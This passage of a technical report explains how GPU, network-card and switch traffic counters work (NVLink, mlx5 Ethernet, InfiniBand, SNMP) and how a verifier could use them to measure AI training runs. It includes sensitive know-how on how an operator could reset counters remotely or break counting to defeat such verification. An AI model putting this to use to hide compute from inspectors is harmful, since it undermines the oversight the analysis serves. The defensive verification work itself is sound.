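Judging by these names, the counters could explain why a switch receives more data than it sends. Suppose a GPU needs the sum of values held by eight GPUs. It sends a read request to the switch, which forwards the request to all eight, adds up their responses and returns one result. If each response is 1 megabyte, the switch takes in 8 megabytes of responses and generates 1. A verifier comparing only the data going in and out would find 7 megabytes missing, but could account for them using the counts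 of incoming and generated responses.

Each record also has a field called "mlid". In InfiniBand, an MLID is the address of a multicast group. If it means the same here, the counters might separate the traffic of different groups of GPUs, and so perhaps of different jobs, which a plain port total can't do. But NVIDIA publishes only the field names, without units, widths or what resets the counts.

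### Width and overflow

NVIDIA doesn't specify the width of any NVLink traffic counter in the NVML and DCGM references, or whether a full counter wraps or saturates. NVML's old utilization function returned its counts in 64-bit variables, which limits how large a count it could report, but the underlying registers could be narrower.

NVIDIA warns that the PCIe byte counts in NVML can wrap, but the NVLink entries have no such warning. The NVLink counters may be wide enough that wrapping isn't a practical concern, or the warning may simply have been left out. The DCGM catalogue labels several processor-cycle counts as "monotonic", meaning that they only increase, but no NVLink traffic field has that label.

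A counter's width greatly affects how long it takes to fill at NVLink speeds. A Blackwell GPU can send 50 gigabytes per second over each of its links, which would fill a 32-bit byte counter in less than a tenth of a second. A 32-bit counter in KiB would take about a minute and a half to fill, and a 64-bit byte counter nearly 12 years. A 64-bit byte counter that sums 36 such links would fill in about four months, although no real job sends at full speed for that long.

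NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, which may contain the answer for some GPUs. On GPUs where the GSP, a small management processor, does this work, the driver may only pass the request to firmware, and the relevant code could be there instead. The driver or firmware could also read a narrow register frequently and add the changes to a wider total in memory. That total would be reliable only if the software always read the register before it wrapped twice.

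An engineer could rule out a 32-bit limit on the reported byte total by sending five gigabytes over one link, which takes a fraction of a second, and confirming that the total passes 4,294,967,295. Ruling out a 48-bit limit would take a little over an hour and a half of traffic at full speed. Testing for a 64-bit limit is impractical because reaching it on one link would take longer than most operators keep a GPU.

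## Ethernet documentation: what network-card statistics include and omit

Ethernet counters have better public documentation than NVLink counters. Internet standards define the main ones, and NVIDIA describes the counters on its own cards in the Linux kernel's documentation. But a single card counts traffic at several points, and the count that administrators usually check first omits RDMA traffic. In a cluster that uses RoCE, RDMA makes up nearly all the traffic between GPUs in different servers.

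### Four places to count

When an ordinary program sends data, the operating system passes it to the network card's driver, which puts it in a queue (a "ring") in the server's memory. The card reads the data from the ring, passes it through a small internal switch and sends it out of the physical port. *Ethtool counters* (2023), part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists counters along this path for the mlx5 driver, which runs NVIDIA's Ethernet and InfiniBand cards.

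| Layer | What does the counting | Main transmit counters | Includes RoCE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface statistics | Software | `tx_bytes` | No |
| Rings | Software, per queue | `tx0_bytes`, `tx1_bytes` and so on | No |
| Virtual port | The card | `tx_vport_unicast_bytes` | No |
| Virtual port | The card | `tx_vport_rdma_unicast_bytes` | Yes |
| Physical port | The card | `tx_bytes_phy` | Yes |

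The receive counters have the same names with `rx` in place of `tx`. An administrator can print the interface statistics with `ip -s link show` and the rest with `ethtool -S`. The top two rows are one measurement, because the mlx5 interface total is the sum of the ring counters.

When two virtual machines on the same card exchange data, the card's internal switch can pass the traffic between them without sending it over the cable, so the virtual port counters rise but the physical port counter doesn't. A separate counter, `vport_loopback_bytes`, records this loopback traffic.

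Some of the software counters overlap. For instance, `tx_tso_bytes` counts data that the card, rather than the operating system, split into packets, and `tx_bytes` includes the same data. A script that added up every counter with "bytes" in its name would count this data at least twice.

### How RDMA bypasses the software counters

With RDMA, a program first registers a region of memory with the card. It then puts requests in a queue that the card reads directly, and the card fetches the data, builds the packets and sends them. The operating system helps to set up the connection but doesn't handle the data. NVIDIA recommends RDMA for AI clusters because transfers run faster without the processor's involvement. The driver increments the ring counters only for packets it handles, so a server could send terabytes of gradients over RDMA while `tx_bytes` rose by a few kilobytes.

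Traffic other than RDMA can also bypass these counters. DPDK is a software kit that lets a program control the card directly and send ordinary Ethernet packets. This traffic does not pass through the driver's rings, but the virtual port's `tx_vport_unicast_bytes` includes it. A Linux feature called XDP runs small programs that can send a packet straight back out of the port it arrived on. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only the virtual and physical port counters include these packets.

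The total bytes sent by the virtual port are the sum of `tx_vport_unicast_bytes`, `tx_vport_rdma_unicast_bytes`, and the multicast and broadcast counts. The RDMA counter has to be included because the documentation's entry for `tx_vport_unicast_bytes` explicitly excludes RDMA. This conflicts with the documentation's general rule that "acceleration" counters, a class that includes the virtual port's RDMA counters, repeat traffic already present in the "informative" ones. Someone who followed that rule would leave the RDMA bytes out of the total.

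### One RoCE transfer, layer by layer

Suppose a GPU server sends one million RoCE packets to another, each with 4,096 bytes of data. Headers and checksums typically add 62 bytes per packet, for a total of 4,158 bytes per packet and 4.158 gigabytes overall. The sender has put the traffic in priority class 3, and no packet is resent.

| Counter | Rise |
|---|---|
| Sender, interface: `tx_bytes` | 0 |
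| Sender, rings: `tx0_bytes` and the others | 0 |
| Sender, virtual port, ordinary: `tx_vport_unicast_bytes` | 0 |
| Sender, virtual port, RDMA: `tx_vport_rdma_unicast_bytes` | About 4.15 billion |
| Sender, physical port: `tx_bytes_phy` | About 4.158 billion |
| Sender, physical port, class 3: `tx_prio3_bytes` | About 4.158 billion |
| First switch, port facing the sender: `ifHCInOctets` | 4.158 billion |
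| Receiver, physical port: `rx_bytes_phy` | 4.158 billion |
| Receiver, virtual port, RDMA: `rx_vport_rdma_unicast_bytes` | About 4.15 billion |
| Receiver, interface: `rx_bytes` | 0 |

In practice the zeros would be small numbers, because the two servers usually first exchange connection details over an ordinary network connection. The receiver also returns acknowledgements, which add a little to the RDMA and physical counts in the other direction.

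The driver also has RDMA counters. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Interface* directs users to the `counters` and `hw_counters` folders under `/sys/class/infiniband/`, which exist for RoCE ports despite the name. `port_xmit_data` counts in units of four bytes, so a 4 GB transfer should add about a billion to it. NVIDIA writes that RDMA counters are available only through these folders, which can't be quite right, since `ethtool` prints the virtual port's RDMA counts.

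The newer counters `rdma_tx_bytes` and `rdma_rx_bytes`, which Haddad added in *RDMA/mlx5*, are simpler to read and count all RDMA bytes on a link. They are off until someone enables them, and they omit earlier traffic unless the packet count for the same direction was already on. The byte and packet counts for each direction share a single counter in the card, which returns to zero only after someone has disabled both. If an administrator enables the packet count on Monday and the byte count on Wednesday, the byte count includes traffic since Monday, so even a newly enabled counter needs a baseline reading.

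### Which bytes of a frame count

Ethernet sends data in frames. A frame starts with a preamble and a start delimiter, eight bytes in total, which help the receiver lock on to the signal. The rest of the frame is a 14-byte header, the contents (padded if very short) and a 4-byte checksum called the FCS. Three definitions of a byte count are in use, and they differ in how much of the frame they include.

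| Definition | Includes | 4,158-byte frame | 64-byte frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 802.3, the Ethernet standard | Contents and padding | 4,140 | 46 |
| Linux interface statistics | Header, contents and padding | 4,154 | 60 |
| Internet standard for remote monitoring | Header, contents, padding and FCS | 4,158 | 64 |

None of the three includes the preamble. *Definitions of Managed Objects for the Ethernet-like Interface Types* (Flick, 2003) converts the IEEE count to the internet count by adding 18 bytes per frame. The two counts differ little for large RoCE packets, but for the smallest frames the IEEE count is 28% lower than the internet count for the same traffic.

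According to the mlx5 documentation, `rx_bytes_phy` includes the header and the FCS, so it should agree with the internet definition. The entry for `tx_bytes_phy` reads only "bytes transmitted on the physical port", and the virtual port entries are no more specific. If the virtual port count leaves out the FCS, it would be four megabytes below the switch's count for the million-packet transfer. A verifier comparing the two would need to know whether the FCS is included before treating a 0.1% gap as a sign of tampering.

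The definitions also differ on which frames count. Under Flick's rules, the byte counters exclude frames that arrive damaged but include intact frames that are later discarded, for instance because the card had no free buffer. They also include control frames, such as the "pause" frames a device sends to ask its neighbour to stop sending briefly. The same standard's packet counters exclude control frames, so dividing bytes by packets slightly overstates the average packet size on a congested link.

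The Linux kernel documentation's *Interface statistics* defines transmitted packets as those the host handed to the card, which may not have sent them all. If the card dropped packets after accepting them, `tx_bytes` would be too high.

The mlx5 counter `rx_bits_phy` has a misleading name. It sounds like `rx_bytes_phy` multiplied by eight, but the documentation defines it as the traffic that "could have been received", for use in calculating error rates. It would presumably increase at the link's full speed even when the link was idle. Akagi (2026) found that `ethtool` didn't show the counter, so it has probably misled few people. Akagi submitted a patch to add it and suggested a different name to avoid confusion.

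### The standard counters for remote monitoring

Administrators usually read switches over the network with SNMP, a protocol for querying equipment. *The Interfaces Group MIB*, published in 2000 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, names and defines the basic traffic counters. The 32-bit byte counters are `ifInOctets` and `ifOutOctets` (an octet is a byte). The 64-bit versions are `ifHCInOctets` and `ifHCOutOctets` (HC stands for high capacity). Any interface faster than 20 megabits per second must have the 64-bit pair, and every port in an AI cluster is far faster than that.

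The older pair must still be present, and it reports the lowest 32 bits of the 64-bit count. When the true total is 10,000,000,000 bytes, `ifInOctets` reads 1,410,065,408. These counters wrap, whereas InfiniBand's basic counters stop at their maximum. At the speed of a modern port, the 32-bit counters wrap several times a second, so a monitoring program that still reads `ifInOctets` gets numbers that look normal but are useless. The 64-bit counters also wrap, but the IETF calculated that a link running at one terabit per second would take almost five years to fill one.

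The standard also discusses keeping 32-bit counters but counting in blocks of 1,024 bytes, much as NVIDIA's NVLink throughput fields do now. It rejects the idea because the counter on a quiet link would stay unchanged for a while and then jump, making the traffic look like bursts.

The most useful part of the standard for a verifier is the `ifCounterDiscontinuityTime` field, which records the last time any of the interface's counters had a break in its count, such as a reset. A program that subtracts one reading from the next must check this field at both readings and discard the difference if the value has changed. It must also check `sysUpTime`, the time since the management software last restarted, because a restart can break the count too. The InfiniBand definitions and NVIDIA's NVLink manuals described earlier have no equivalent.

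Suppose a verifier reads 8 terabytes at noon and 9 terabytes at one o'clock, and the field shows a break at 12:40. The break makes the one-terabyte difference, which the verifier would otherwise have accepted as the hour's traffic, worthless. The verifier can't recover the correct figure, because the standard doesn't preserve the last value before the break. The field also records only the latest break, so five breaks in the same hour look like one. An operator who caused one break in every reading interval would leave a compliant program with no usable totals, though the verifier would know that the totals were unusable.

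The field depends on honest software, because the equipment's own management agent sets it. Under the standard, agents should not update it "unless absolutely necessary", since the reader loses some data with every update. The IETF had found that many agents and monitoring programs did not correctly follow the rule that the field replaced. Linux's interface statistics, which are separate from SNMP, have no such field. Linux requires drivers to keep the counts when an administrator takes an interface down and brings it up again, but that is a much weaker guarantee than a record of every break in the counts.

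A smaller problem is that SNMP identifies each interface by a number, `ifIndex`, which can change when the equipment restarts. A program that compares "interface 7" before and after a restart might be comparing two different ports. The interface table can also have one row for a physical link and another for a bundle of links that includes it, so adding up all the rows can count the same bytes twice.

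### Standard names and vendors' names

Cisco, one of the largest makers of switches, uses the same `ifHCInOctets` in its documentation, so a verifier can ask for that counter on equipment from either company. Linux has a similar rule for network cards, which Kicinski (2020) wrote into the kernel's documentation in a patch. A driver must report the standard quantities through the standard interface, not under names of its own. The `rx_bytes` that `ip` prints should therefore have the same definition on every card.

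Most of what `ethtool -S` prints has no such protection. The mlx5 driver defines names such as `tx_vport_rdma_unicast_bytes` and `tx_bytes_phy`, though some of the quantities they report come from standards. Linux more recently added standard groups of statistics to `ethtool`. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the card should maintain these counts, not the driver. The groups in the documentation's example cover frames, errors and packet sizes but include no byte total.

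AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI chips, sells a network card for AI clusters with a quite different set of counters. AMD's *List of Available AINIC Metrics* includes two byte totals for the port, one for all bytes and one for only those in good frames. For RDMA, it lists only packet counts. In AMD's sample output, one interface has sent 3,244,137,635 RDMA packets, which would amount to 13.3 terabytes at 4,096 bytes of data each, or 0.83 terabytes at 256 bytes each. A verifier would have to use the port's byte total, which also includes non-RDMA traffic.

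Broadcom's driver counts RoCE bytes, but the counter names can be ambiguous. A copy of its source hosted by OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project, has RDMA counters called `rx_bytes` and `tx_bytes`, the same names as the ordinary interface statistics that omit RDMA on an mlx5 card. Another version, in a change by Maheswaran, uses the clearer name `tx_roce_only_bytes`. That change also renamed `oos_drop_count` to `out_of_sequence`, and AMD has renamed its priority counters too. A column headed `tx_bytes` in an old log could be either kind of count, and only the driver's name and version would show which.

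Switches, too, can count RoCE traffic separately. NVIDIA's *Monitor the RoCE Service* describes a display of each switch's RoCE counters, with separate figures for general traffic, RoCE traffic and the notification packets that signal senders to slow down.

### Ports, queues, priorities and virtual machines

How finely a verifier can divide the traffic depends on the card.

| Division | NVIDIA mlx5 | AMD AI network card |
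|---|---|---|
| Whole port | Bytes and packets | Bytes and packets |
| Ordinary queue | Bytes and packets | Dropped packets only |
| RDMA queue pair | Not in the `ethtool` list | Packets |
| Priority class (0–7) | Bytes and packets | Packets |
| One virtual machine's RDMA traffic | Bytes and packets, at its virtual port | Packets |

A queue pair is the send queue and receive queue at one end of an RDMA connection. Counts per queue pair are the closest either card comes to separating jobs, since two jobs would normally use different connections. But AMD's counts are in packets, and someone would still need to know which program had opened each queue pair.

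The operator decides which traffic goes in which priority class, as with InfiniBand's service levels, so a class's byte counter is not a reliable measure of any one kind of traffic. Operators often give RoCE its own class so that switches can treat it differently, and if that is class 3, `tx_prio3_bytes` is a good measure of RoCE traffic.

Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, where fewer counters are visible. An mlx5 card doesn't show its physical port counters to virtual machines, so a verifier with access only to a virtual machine couldn't compare that machine's traffic with the traffic on the cable. AMD's port statistics are also visible only from the host. However, the host gets only packet counts for a virtual machine's share of the AMD card, and the byte counts are available only from inside the virtual machine.

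Port totals can also include too much traffic. Some cards serve several servers, and the Linux kernel documentation warns that standard `ethtool` counts on such cards may include traffic for all of them. A verifier who read the same port from each of four servers and added the results could report four times the real traffic. The card's serial number would reveal the mistake. AMD's sample output includes a serial number with every port reading, but its RDMA readings include only the names of the server ("ubuntu" in the sample) and the interface.

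## Access rules: who can read, reset or reconfigure the counters

An operator with administrator rights can read every family of counters described so far. The families differ in who else can read them, whether they have a reset command, and whether a reader can later tell that someone used that command.

| Counters | Who can read them | Who can reset them by command | Record of a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
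| InfiniBand ports | Users of the server; other devices on the network | Anyone who can send a performance request, unless a key prevents it | None in the counters |
| NVLink on GPUs | Apparently any user for basic counts; normally only administrators for profiling counters | Nobody, through NVML's current traffic-counter functions | None documented |
| Ethernet cards under Linux | Any user of the server | Administrators, with vendors' tools | None in the standard statistics |
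| Ethernet switches | Anyone to whom the operator gives access | Administrators, for some displays | Time of the latest break, if the switch follows the standard |

### Resetting InfiniBand counters over the network

InfiniBand has the most open access rules. According to ManKier, `perfquery -r` prints the counters and then resets them, while `perfquery -R` resets them without printing. Both work on remote devices, as ordinary reads do, so `perfquery -r 32 1` can reset a port on a switch or in another server. Adding `-a` applies the command to all of the device's ports.

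These options exist because the 32-bit data counters fill quickly, so a monitoring program that relies on the basic set has to reset them regularly. Each reset makes the count slightly less accurate, because the tool sends it as a separate request after the read, and no reading includes the bytes that pass in between. On a port carrying 50 gigabytes per second, a one-millisecond gap would leave 50 megabytes uncounted.

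A reset also affects everyone else who reads the port's counters. If one program resets a counter every minute and a verifier's program subtracts hourly readings, the verifier's totals will be wrong even though nobody meant to deceive.

Resets can also be selective. The manual's examples include one command that resets only a port's error counters and another that resets only its other counters, including the traffic counts. So even if a port's error count has not been reset for months, its traffic count may have been.

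To send such a request, a program needs access to a device file on its own server, such as `/dev/infiniband/umad0`. *MKeys*, a set of slides from Los Alamos National Security, the company that ran the Los Alamos laboratory, shows this file with permissions that let every user read and write it, and warns that ordinary users could then send management packets and even disable ports. If only administrators can open the file, resetting a card's counters requires administrator rights on some server in the network, but not necessarily on the server that contains the card.

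Partitions can restrict access further. According to NVIDIA's guide to InfiniBand security, devices enforce partitions on all packets except those for subnet management, so performance requests should have to obey them. NVIDIA also advises operators to make ordinary servers "limited members" of the default partition. Limited members can exchange packets only with full members, so one cloud customer's server couldn't use that partition to query another customer's card. Two full members of the same partition could still query each other's cards, so a partition gives little protection within a single customer's cluster.

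### What the management keys protect

InfiniBand devices can also require a management request to include a key, a 64-bit number in the header that the device compares with the number it holds. NVIDIA describes these keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations, so a key works much like a password sent with each request. It can block a request from an outsider, but it can't prove that the reply is genuine.

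Each key covers one class of requests. The best known is the M_Key, which covers requests from the subnet manager, the program that assigns a network's addresses, routes and partitions. The manual for UFM, NVIDIA's network management software, describes a protection level at which devices require this key only for changes, and a higher one at which they also require it for reads. Neither level protects the port counters, because requests for them belong to the performance class. The perfquery tool accepts an M_Key, probably because it shares its list of options with related tools.

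The relevant key is the PM_Key. NVIDIA's security guide describes it as a key for retrieving counters and, "optionally", for limiting who can reset them, but it is hard to tell from the documentation how an operator would turn it on:

- The guide's table of supported keys omits it, and the guide's hardening steps, which are meant to cover every class in use, have none for it.
- The UFM manual lists four kinds of key that the subnet manager can configure, without the PM_Key.
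- NVIDIA's *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes* list the same four classes for periodic key changes.
- NVIDIA (2025) lists five kinds for periodic changes in its Quantum-2 switch firmware, again without the PM_Key.
- NVIDIA's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation* does give the diagnostic tool ibdiagnet an option for PM_Keys that the subnet manager has generated. The examples under that entry use the option for a different key, so somebody may have copied the entry and not finished it.

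A verifier should therefore assume that the counters have no key protection until a test on the actual equipment shows otherwise.

The operator would control even a working PM_Key, because the operator runs the subnet manager, and ibdiagnet reads the keys from files that list them by device. A cloud provider could use a PM_Key to stop customers from resetting counters while still being able to reset them itself. To restrain the provider, the verifier would have to hold the key and keep it from the provider, but the provider's own monitoring tools need it.

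NVIDIA's key system also has a recovery feature that weakens it as a permanent lock. When a device receives a wrong key, it notifies the subnet manager and waits for a set period (NVIDIA recommends 60 seconds for most keys). If no reply comes, the device drops the protection so that a replacement can take over from a crashed manager. An operator can make the device wait indefinitely by setting the period to zero. Because of this feature, the protection depends on a program that the operator runs.

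The subnet manager logs key violations, which are requests with the wrong key. If the same requester repeats a violation, the manager logs only certain repeats (numbers 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on) to keep the log short. A reset with the right key, or on a port that requires no key, wouldn't appear in this log.

### The NVLink commands that NVIDIA withdrew

Three old NVML functions could freeze an NVLink traffic count, reset it or change what it measured. NVIDIA's documentation for the R550 drivers already marked all three as "no longer supported", and the *NVML API Reference Guide*, updated in September 2026, still does. The nvidia-smi help text in the forum thread *Got a message "Failed to get throughput counters"* also labels the traffic reset as deprecated, but still offers a reset for error counters.

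This helps anyone who shares a GPU's counters with other programs, because one tool can no longer use these functions to zero another's baseline. However, the functions may still work in older drivers, and the operator chooses which driver to install. NVIDIA doesn't specify what happens when a program calls one of them today, but the call presumably returns the "not supported" error included in the listed results.

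NVML has also gained lower-level hardware access. According to NVIDIA's *PRM Access*, the function `nvmlDeviceReadWritePRM_v1` can read or write a "PRM register" on Blackwell and newer GPUs under Linux. PRM probably stands for "programmer's reference manual", Mellanox's term for its register documentation. A user without permission gets an error, but NVIDIA doesn't specify who has it.

It is also unclear how much the function can change. NVIDIA's *Change Log*, which dates the function to version 580, mentions only reading registers, but the reference page says it can also write to them. Neither page lists the registers that accept writes, so an outsider can't tell from them whether the function could reset a traffic count. The withdrawal of the older commands therefore doesn't prove that no command on the server can reset one.

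Version 595 added a related read-only function. It returns 22 named values, none of which is a byte total. Several would still help a verifier, including the number of times a link has gone down and the time since its last recovery. If a traffic count stopped at 14:00 and these values showed that the link failed then, the operator's claim that a cable was faulty would be more believable.

For Rubin and newer GPUs, version 615 added a short history of NVLink counts. About every 100 milliseconds, NVML records a raw count of flits, the small units in which the link carries data. NVIDIA intends programs to collect these samples about every two seconds. A fall in the count between two samples could reveal a reset that hourly readings would miss. But a program that waits too long between requests can lose samples, so the verifier would need to keep a collection program running continuously on the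 operator's server or trust the operator's copy of the samples.

### Why NVIDIA restricts some GPU readings

Ordinary users seem to be able to read basic NVLink counts. In the forum thread, someone prints them with nvidia-smi from what looks like an ordinary user's command prompt, although this is weak evidence that every system allows it.

Profiling counters, which give developers low-level measurements of a GPU's activity, have stricter rules. Since driver versions 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, ordinary users have needed an administrator to grant them access, according to *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA's help page for the resulting error message. On Linux, the traditional control is the driver setting `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers`, where 1 restricts the counters and 0 opens them to everyone. The restriction probably covers DCGM's profiling rates for NVLink, though the page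 doesn't list the affected counters individually.

NVIDIA introduced the restriction because of research by computer scientists at the University of California, Riverside. Dark Reading's *New Side-Channel Attacks Target Graphics Processing Units* describes three sets of attacks. Two could reveal a person's browsing history and passwords, and the third could reveal details of an organisation's neural network. Tenable's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) records the flaw as a side channel, meaning an attacker infers private data from the measurable effects of processing it. The attacker needs an account on the same machine and can't exploit the flaw over the network.

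The restriction therefore protects users from one another but does not limit the operator's own access. For a verifier, it is mostly an obstacle. A reading detailed enough to reveal a training run may also reveal something about the model, so an operator can give a genuine security reason for refusing access.

Newer drivers make a compromise easier. From the R610 series, an administrator on Linux can give a particular user one of three permissions:

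| Permission | Access |
|---|---|
| `profiler-context` | Profiling within a context, a program's own session on the GPU |
| `profiler-device` | The same, plus profiling of the whole GPU |
| `trace-device` | Hardware traces of the whole GPU |

An operator could give an inspector's account the `profiler-device` permission without making the inspector an administrator. The permission would apply to every GPU the account can already use, because NVIDIA doesn't allow a grant for a single GPU. The operator could withdraw it at any time by changing a file's permissions, so the inspector could see the readings but couldn't guarantee that they would continue.

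### Ethernet cards and switches

Linux has looser access rules for Ethernet counters. Any user of a server can normally read them with `ip` and `ethtool -S`, but neither program has an option that simply sets them to zero.

Administrators can also clear a port's counters with mlxlink, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool for its network hardware. `ethtool` can ask the driver to reset parts of the card, but the effect on the counts depends on the driver. Switching off the optional RDMA counters on NVIDIA's cards also resets those counters.

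A remote reader has less control over the counters on an Ethernet switch than over those on an InfiniBand device. The internet standard for interface counters makes `ifHCInOctets` and related counters read-only, so a monitoring program that uses SNMP can read a byte count but can't reset it. The operator decides who may use SNMP and can create a read-only account for a verifier.

The command line on the same switch may behave differently. In Cisco's IOS software, an administrator's `clear counters` command zeroes the figures shown on the command line but not the SNMP counters, so two correct readings of one port can differ by terabytes. The command line also shows when its figures were last cleared, which would explain the difference. A verifier should use the SNMP count and check it against the standard's field that records when counting was last interrupted.

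### Resets caused by maintenance

Most counter resets in a large cluster probably come from ordinary maintenance. Whether an event resets a count depends largely on where the count is stored. A total in the driver's memory disappears when an administrator unloads the driver, whereas a total in a card's register can survive until the card is reset or loses power. Manufacturers rarely document these effects, so the entries below are partly inferred from where each count is stored.

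| Event | Interface statistics (mlx5) | Hardware counts on a network card | NVLink counts on a GPU | Switch at the other end of the cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link goes down and recovers | Kept | Probably kept | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Driver reload | Reset | Probably kept | Unclear | Kept |
| Reset of the card or GPU | Depends on the driver | Probably reset | Probably reset | Kept |
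| Server reboot | Reset | Probably reset | Reset for GPM byte counts; unclear for others | Kept |

Traffic counters probably keep their values when a link fails. InfiniBand's basic counter set includes a count of link failures, and NVIDIA's GPU registers have a similar one. These counts would be useless if every failure reset them to zero. This is indirect evidence about the traffic counters, so a verifier would want to test them.

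The switch's counters are the most useful to a verifier because rebooting a server doesn't reboot the switch at the other end of its cable, so the switch's count can cover the gap in the server's record. For NVLink, this applies only where the switch chips are in separate trays, as in NVIDIA's current racks. In older servers, the GPUs and switch chips share a chassis, so a power cut would affect both.

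NVML also has a function, added in version 595, that could help to detect driver reloads. It returns the total number of seconds for which a GPU has had its driver loaded. If two readings are taken 24 hours (86,400 seconds) apart but the total has risen by only 86,100, the driver was unloaded for five minutes, and any count it kept may have restarted. A gap of only a second or two could be too small to distinguish from errors in the timing of the readings.

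This total appears to belong to BBX, a group of data that the GPU periodically saves to the inforom, a small permanent memory on its circuit board. If so, the total survives a power cut, like the monotonic counters that O'Gara and colleagues propose for a secure meter. NVIDIA could presumably save a traffic total there too, although none of the NVLink fields in its public lists is described as being saved there.

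### Control of the software path

Removing the reset command prevents an engineer from zeroing a counter by accident and one monitoring tool from spoiling another's readings. But the operator still controls the software that carries the number from the register to the reader, and anyone who can replace that software can change the reported value without resetting the counter.

All three counter families share a weakness, because each reading depends on the driver or agent that reports it. Drivers on the operator's server supply the NVLink counts and the Ethernet interface statistics. For InfiniBand, NVIDIA notes that the agent that answers a performance request may collect its data from hardware, firmware or software. A switch's count avoids the server's software but depends on the switch's management agent.

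File permissions and management keys don't restrict the operator, who grants the permissions and distributes the keys. Signed firmware limits what the operator can replace, and attestation can show which firmware a device is running, but the operator still controls the driver and monitoring tools above the firmware.

NVIDIA already offers cloud providers a partial separation between administrator rights on a server and control of its hardware. Its security guide describes a feature called Secure Host, for providers that rent out whole servers. The customer has administrator rights on the server but can't use them to change the network card's protected settings, including a firewall that stops the server from sending subnet management packets. But the provider keeps control of those settings, and in a verification scheme the provider may be the party under inspection.

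A meter could keep its reset command if the device signed a record of each reset and the counter's last value before it. Suppose an operator resets a port's counter at 3 terabytes and it then counts another 2. The verifier could add the signed value to the current one and get 5 terabytes. If the verifier had only the Ethernet standard's record of the latest break in the count, it would miss the first 3 terabytes unless somebody had read the counter just before the reset.

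## A worked calculation: the counters during one training job

A count can be lost to overflow as well as to a reset. The time a counter takes to fill depends on its width, its unit and the speed of the port. A 400 Gb/s InfiniBand port can send 50 gigabytes per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and an Ethernet port with the same rating can send about as much. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over its NVLink links combined. The times below assume that the port sends continuously at full speed.

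| Counter | Speed | Time to fill | Basis for the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, bytes (Ethernet's `ifOutOctets`) | 50 GB/s | 0.086 seconds | Internet standard |
| 32 bits, four-byte words (InfiniBand's basic set) | 50 GB/s | 0.34 seconds | Linux kernel definitions |
| 64 bits, bytes (Ethernet's `ifHCOutOctets`) | 50 GB/s | 11.7 years | Internet standard |
| 64 bits, four-byte words (InfiniBand's extended set) | 50 GB/s | 46.8 years | Linux kernel definitions |
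| 32 bits, KiB (NVLink throughput fields) | 900 GB/s | 4.9 seconds | Assumed |
| 48 bits, bytes (NVLink 5 total) | 900 GB/s | 5.2 minutes | Assumed |
| 64 bits, bytes (NVLink 5 total) | 900 GB/s | 237 days | Assumed |

The NVLink widths are assumptions because NVIDIA doesn't document them. The figure of 237 days also assumes an unsigned number. A signed number would last half as long, about 119 days, because one bit holds the sign. With the mlx5 driver, the 46.8 years for InfiniBand's extended set fall to 11.7, because the driver calculates the word counts from 64-bit byte counts on the card.

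The size of a monitoring program's variables doesn't reliably show these counter widths. Debian's *class_infiniband.go*, source code from a monitoring library, stores the value of the `port_xmit_data` file as a 64-bit number, even though on some servers that value comes from a 32-bit counter.

### One step of training

Suppose an operator trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 servers, each with eight Blackwell GPUs and one 400 Gb/s network card per GPU. The software splits the model across the eight GPUs in each server, so each server holds a full copy and each GPU holds 8.75 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each GPU's share of the gradient is 17.5 gigabytes.

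At every step, the 64 GPUs that hold the same eighth of the model, one in each server, must add up their gradients. A common method is ring all-reduce, in which the software arranges the 64 GPUs in a ring and cuts each GPU's gradient into 64 pieces of about 273 megabytes. In each of the first 63 rounds, every GPU sends one piece to the next GPU, which adds its own values for that piece. Each GPU then holds one fully summed piece, and another 63 rounds pass the summed pieces around the ring until every GPU has them all.

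For p GPUs and a gradient of M bytes, each GPU therefore sends 2 × (p − 1)/p × M bytes. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula in its tutorial on training traffic. Each GPU in this job sends 2 × 63/64 × 17.5 gigabytes, or about 34.5 gigabytes, per step. That is 8.6 billion four-byte words, twice what InfiniBand's 32-bit counter can hold. The counter would reach its maximum halfway through the first exchange and stay there for the rest of the run. A 32-bit packet counter would last longer, about 510 steps with the largest packets.

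Over 100,000 steps, each card sends about 3.4 petabytes. This is only 0.005% of the range of a 64-bit word counter.

Avesani and colleagues also timed gradient exchanges on a small cluster with 10 Gb/s links, and the results fit the formula only loosely. If the gradient was the 256 megabytes in their reference example, the exchange should have taken at least 0.20 seconds with two GPUs, 0.31 with four and 0.35 with seven, but they measured 0.17, 0.25 and 0.34 seconds. The times rise with the number of GPUs, as expected, but are too short for the links to have carried that many bytes. Perhaps the measured times left out part of the exchange that overlapped with computation, or the gradient was smaller.

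### Traffic inside the server

The NVLink counters would rise much faster. GPUs that split the calculations within a layer must combine their intermediate results, typically with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Suppose the model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, and each server processes 65,536 tokens per step. Each all-reduce then covers about 1.07 gigabytes, and a step needs 320 of them. With eight GPUs in a ring, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 1.07 × 320, or about 601 gigabytes per step, more than 17 times as much as its network card sends. The figure would be different if the NVLink switches added the results instead of the GPUs.

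A 32-bit counter in KiB would overflow after about seven steps, while a 64-bit total in bytes would use 0.3% of its range after 100,000 steps.

The two totals also depend on different features of the job. The servers exchange gradients once per step, however many tokens the step processes. An operator could double the tokens per step and halve the number of steps, leaving total computation roughly unchanged. The network cards would then send half as much over the whole run, but the NVLink total would stay about the same. A verifier estimating the size of the run from the network count alone would be wrong by a factor of two.

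The number of bytes sent also depends on the method the software uses. ZeRO-3, which saves memory by dividing the parameters among GPUs instead of keeping a copy on each, sends about 1.5 times as many bytes, according to Avesani and colleagues. Here that would be 5.2 petabytes per card. Their tutorial also describes a tree-shaped all-reduce, which sends the same total as a ring but divides it unevenly among the GPUs. In a simple binary tree, a GPU at the end of a branch would send 17.5 gigabytes per step, while one in the middle with two branches below it would send 52.5. A verifier therefore needs to know which method the software used before multiplying one card's reading by 512.

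### Polling every second

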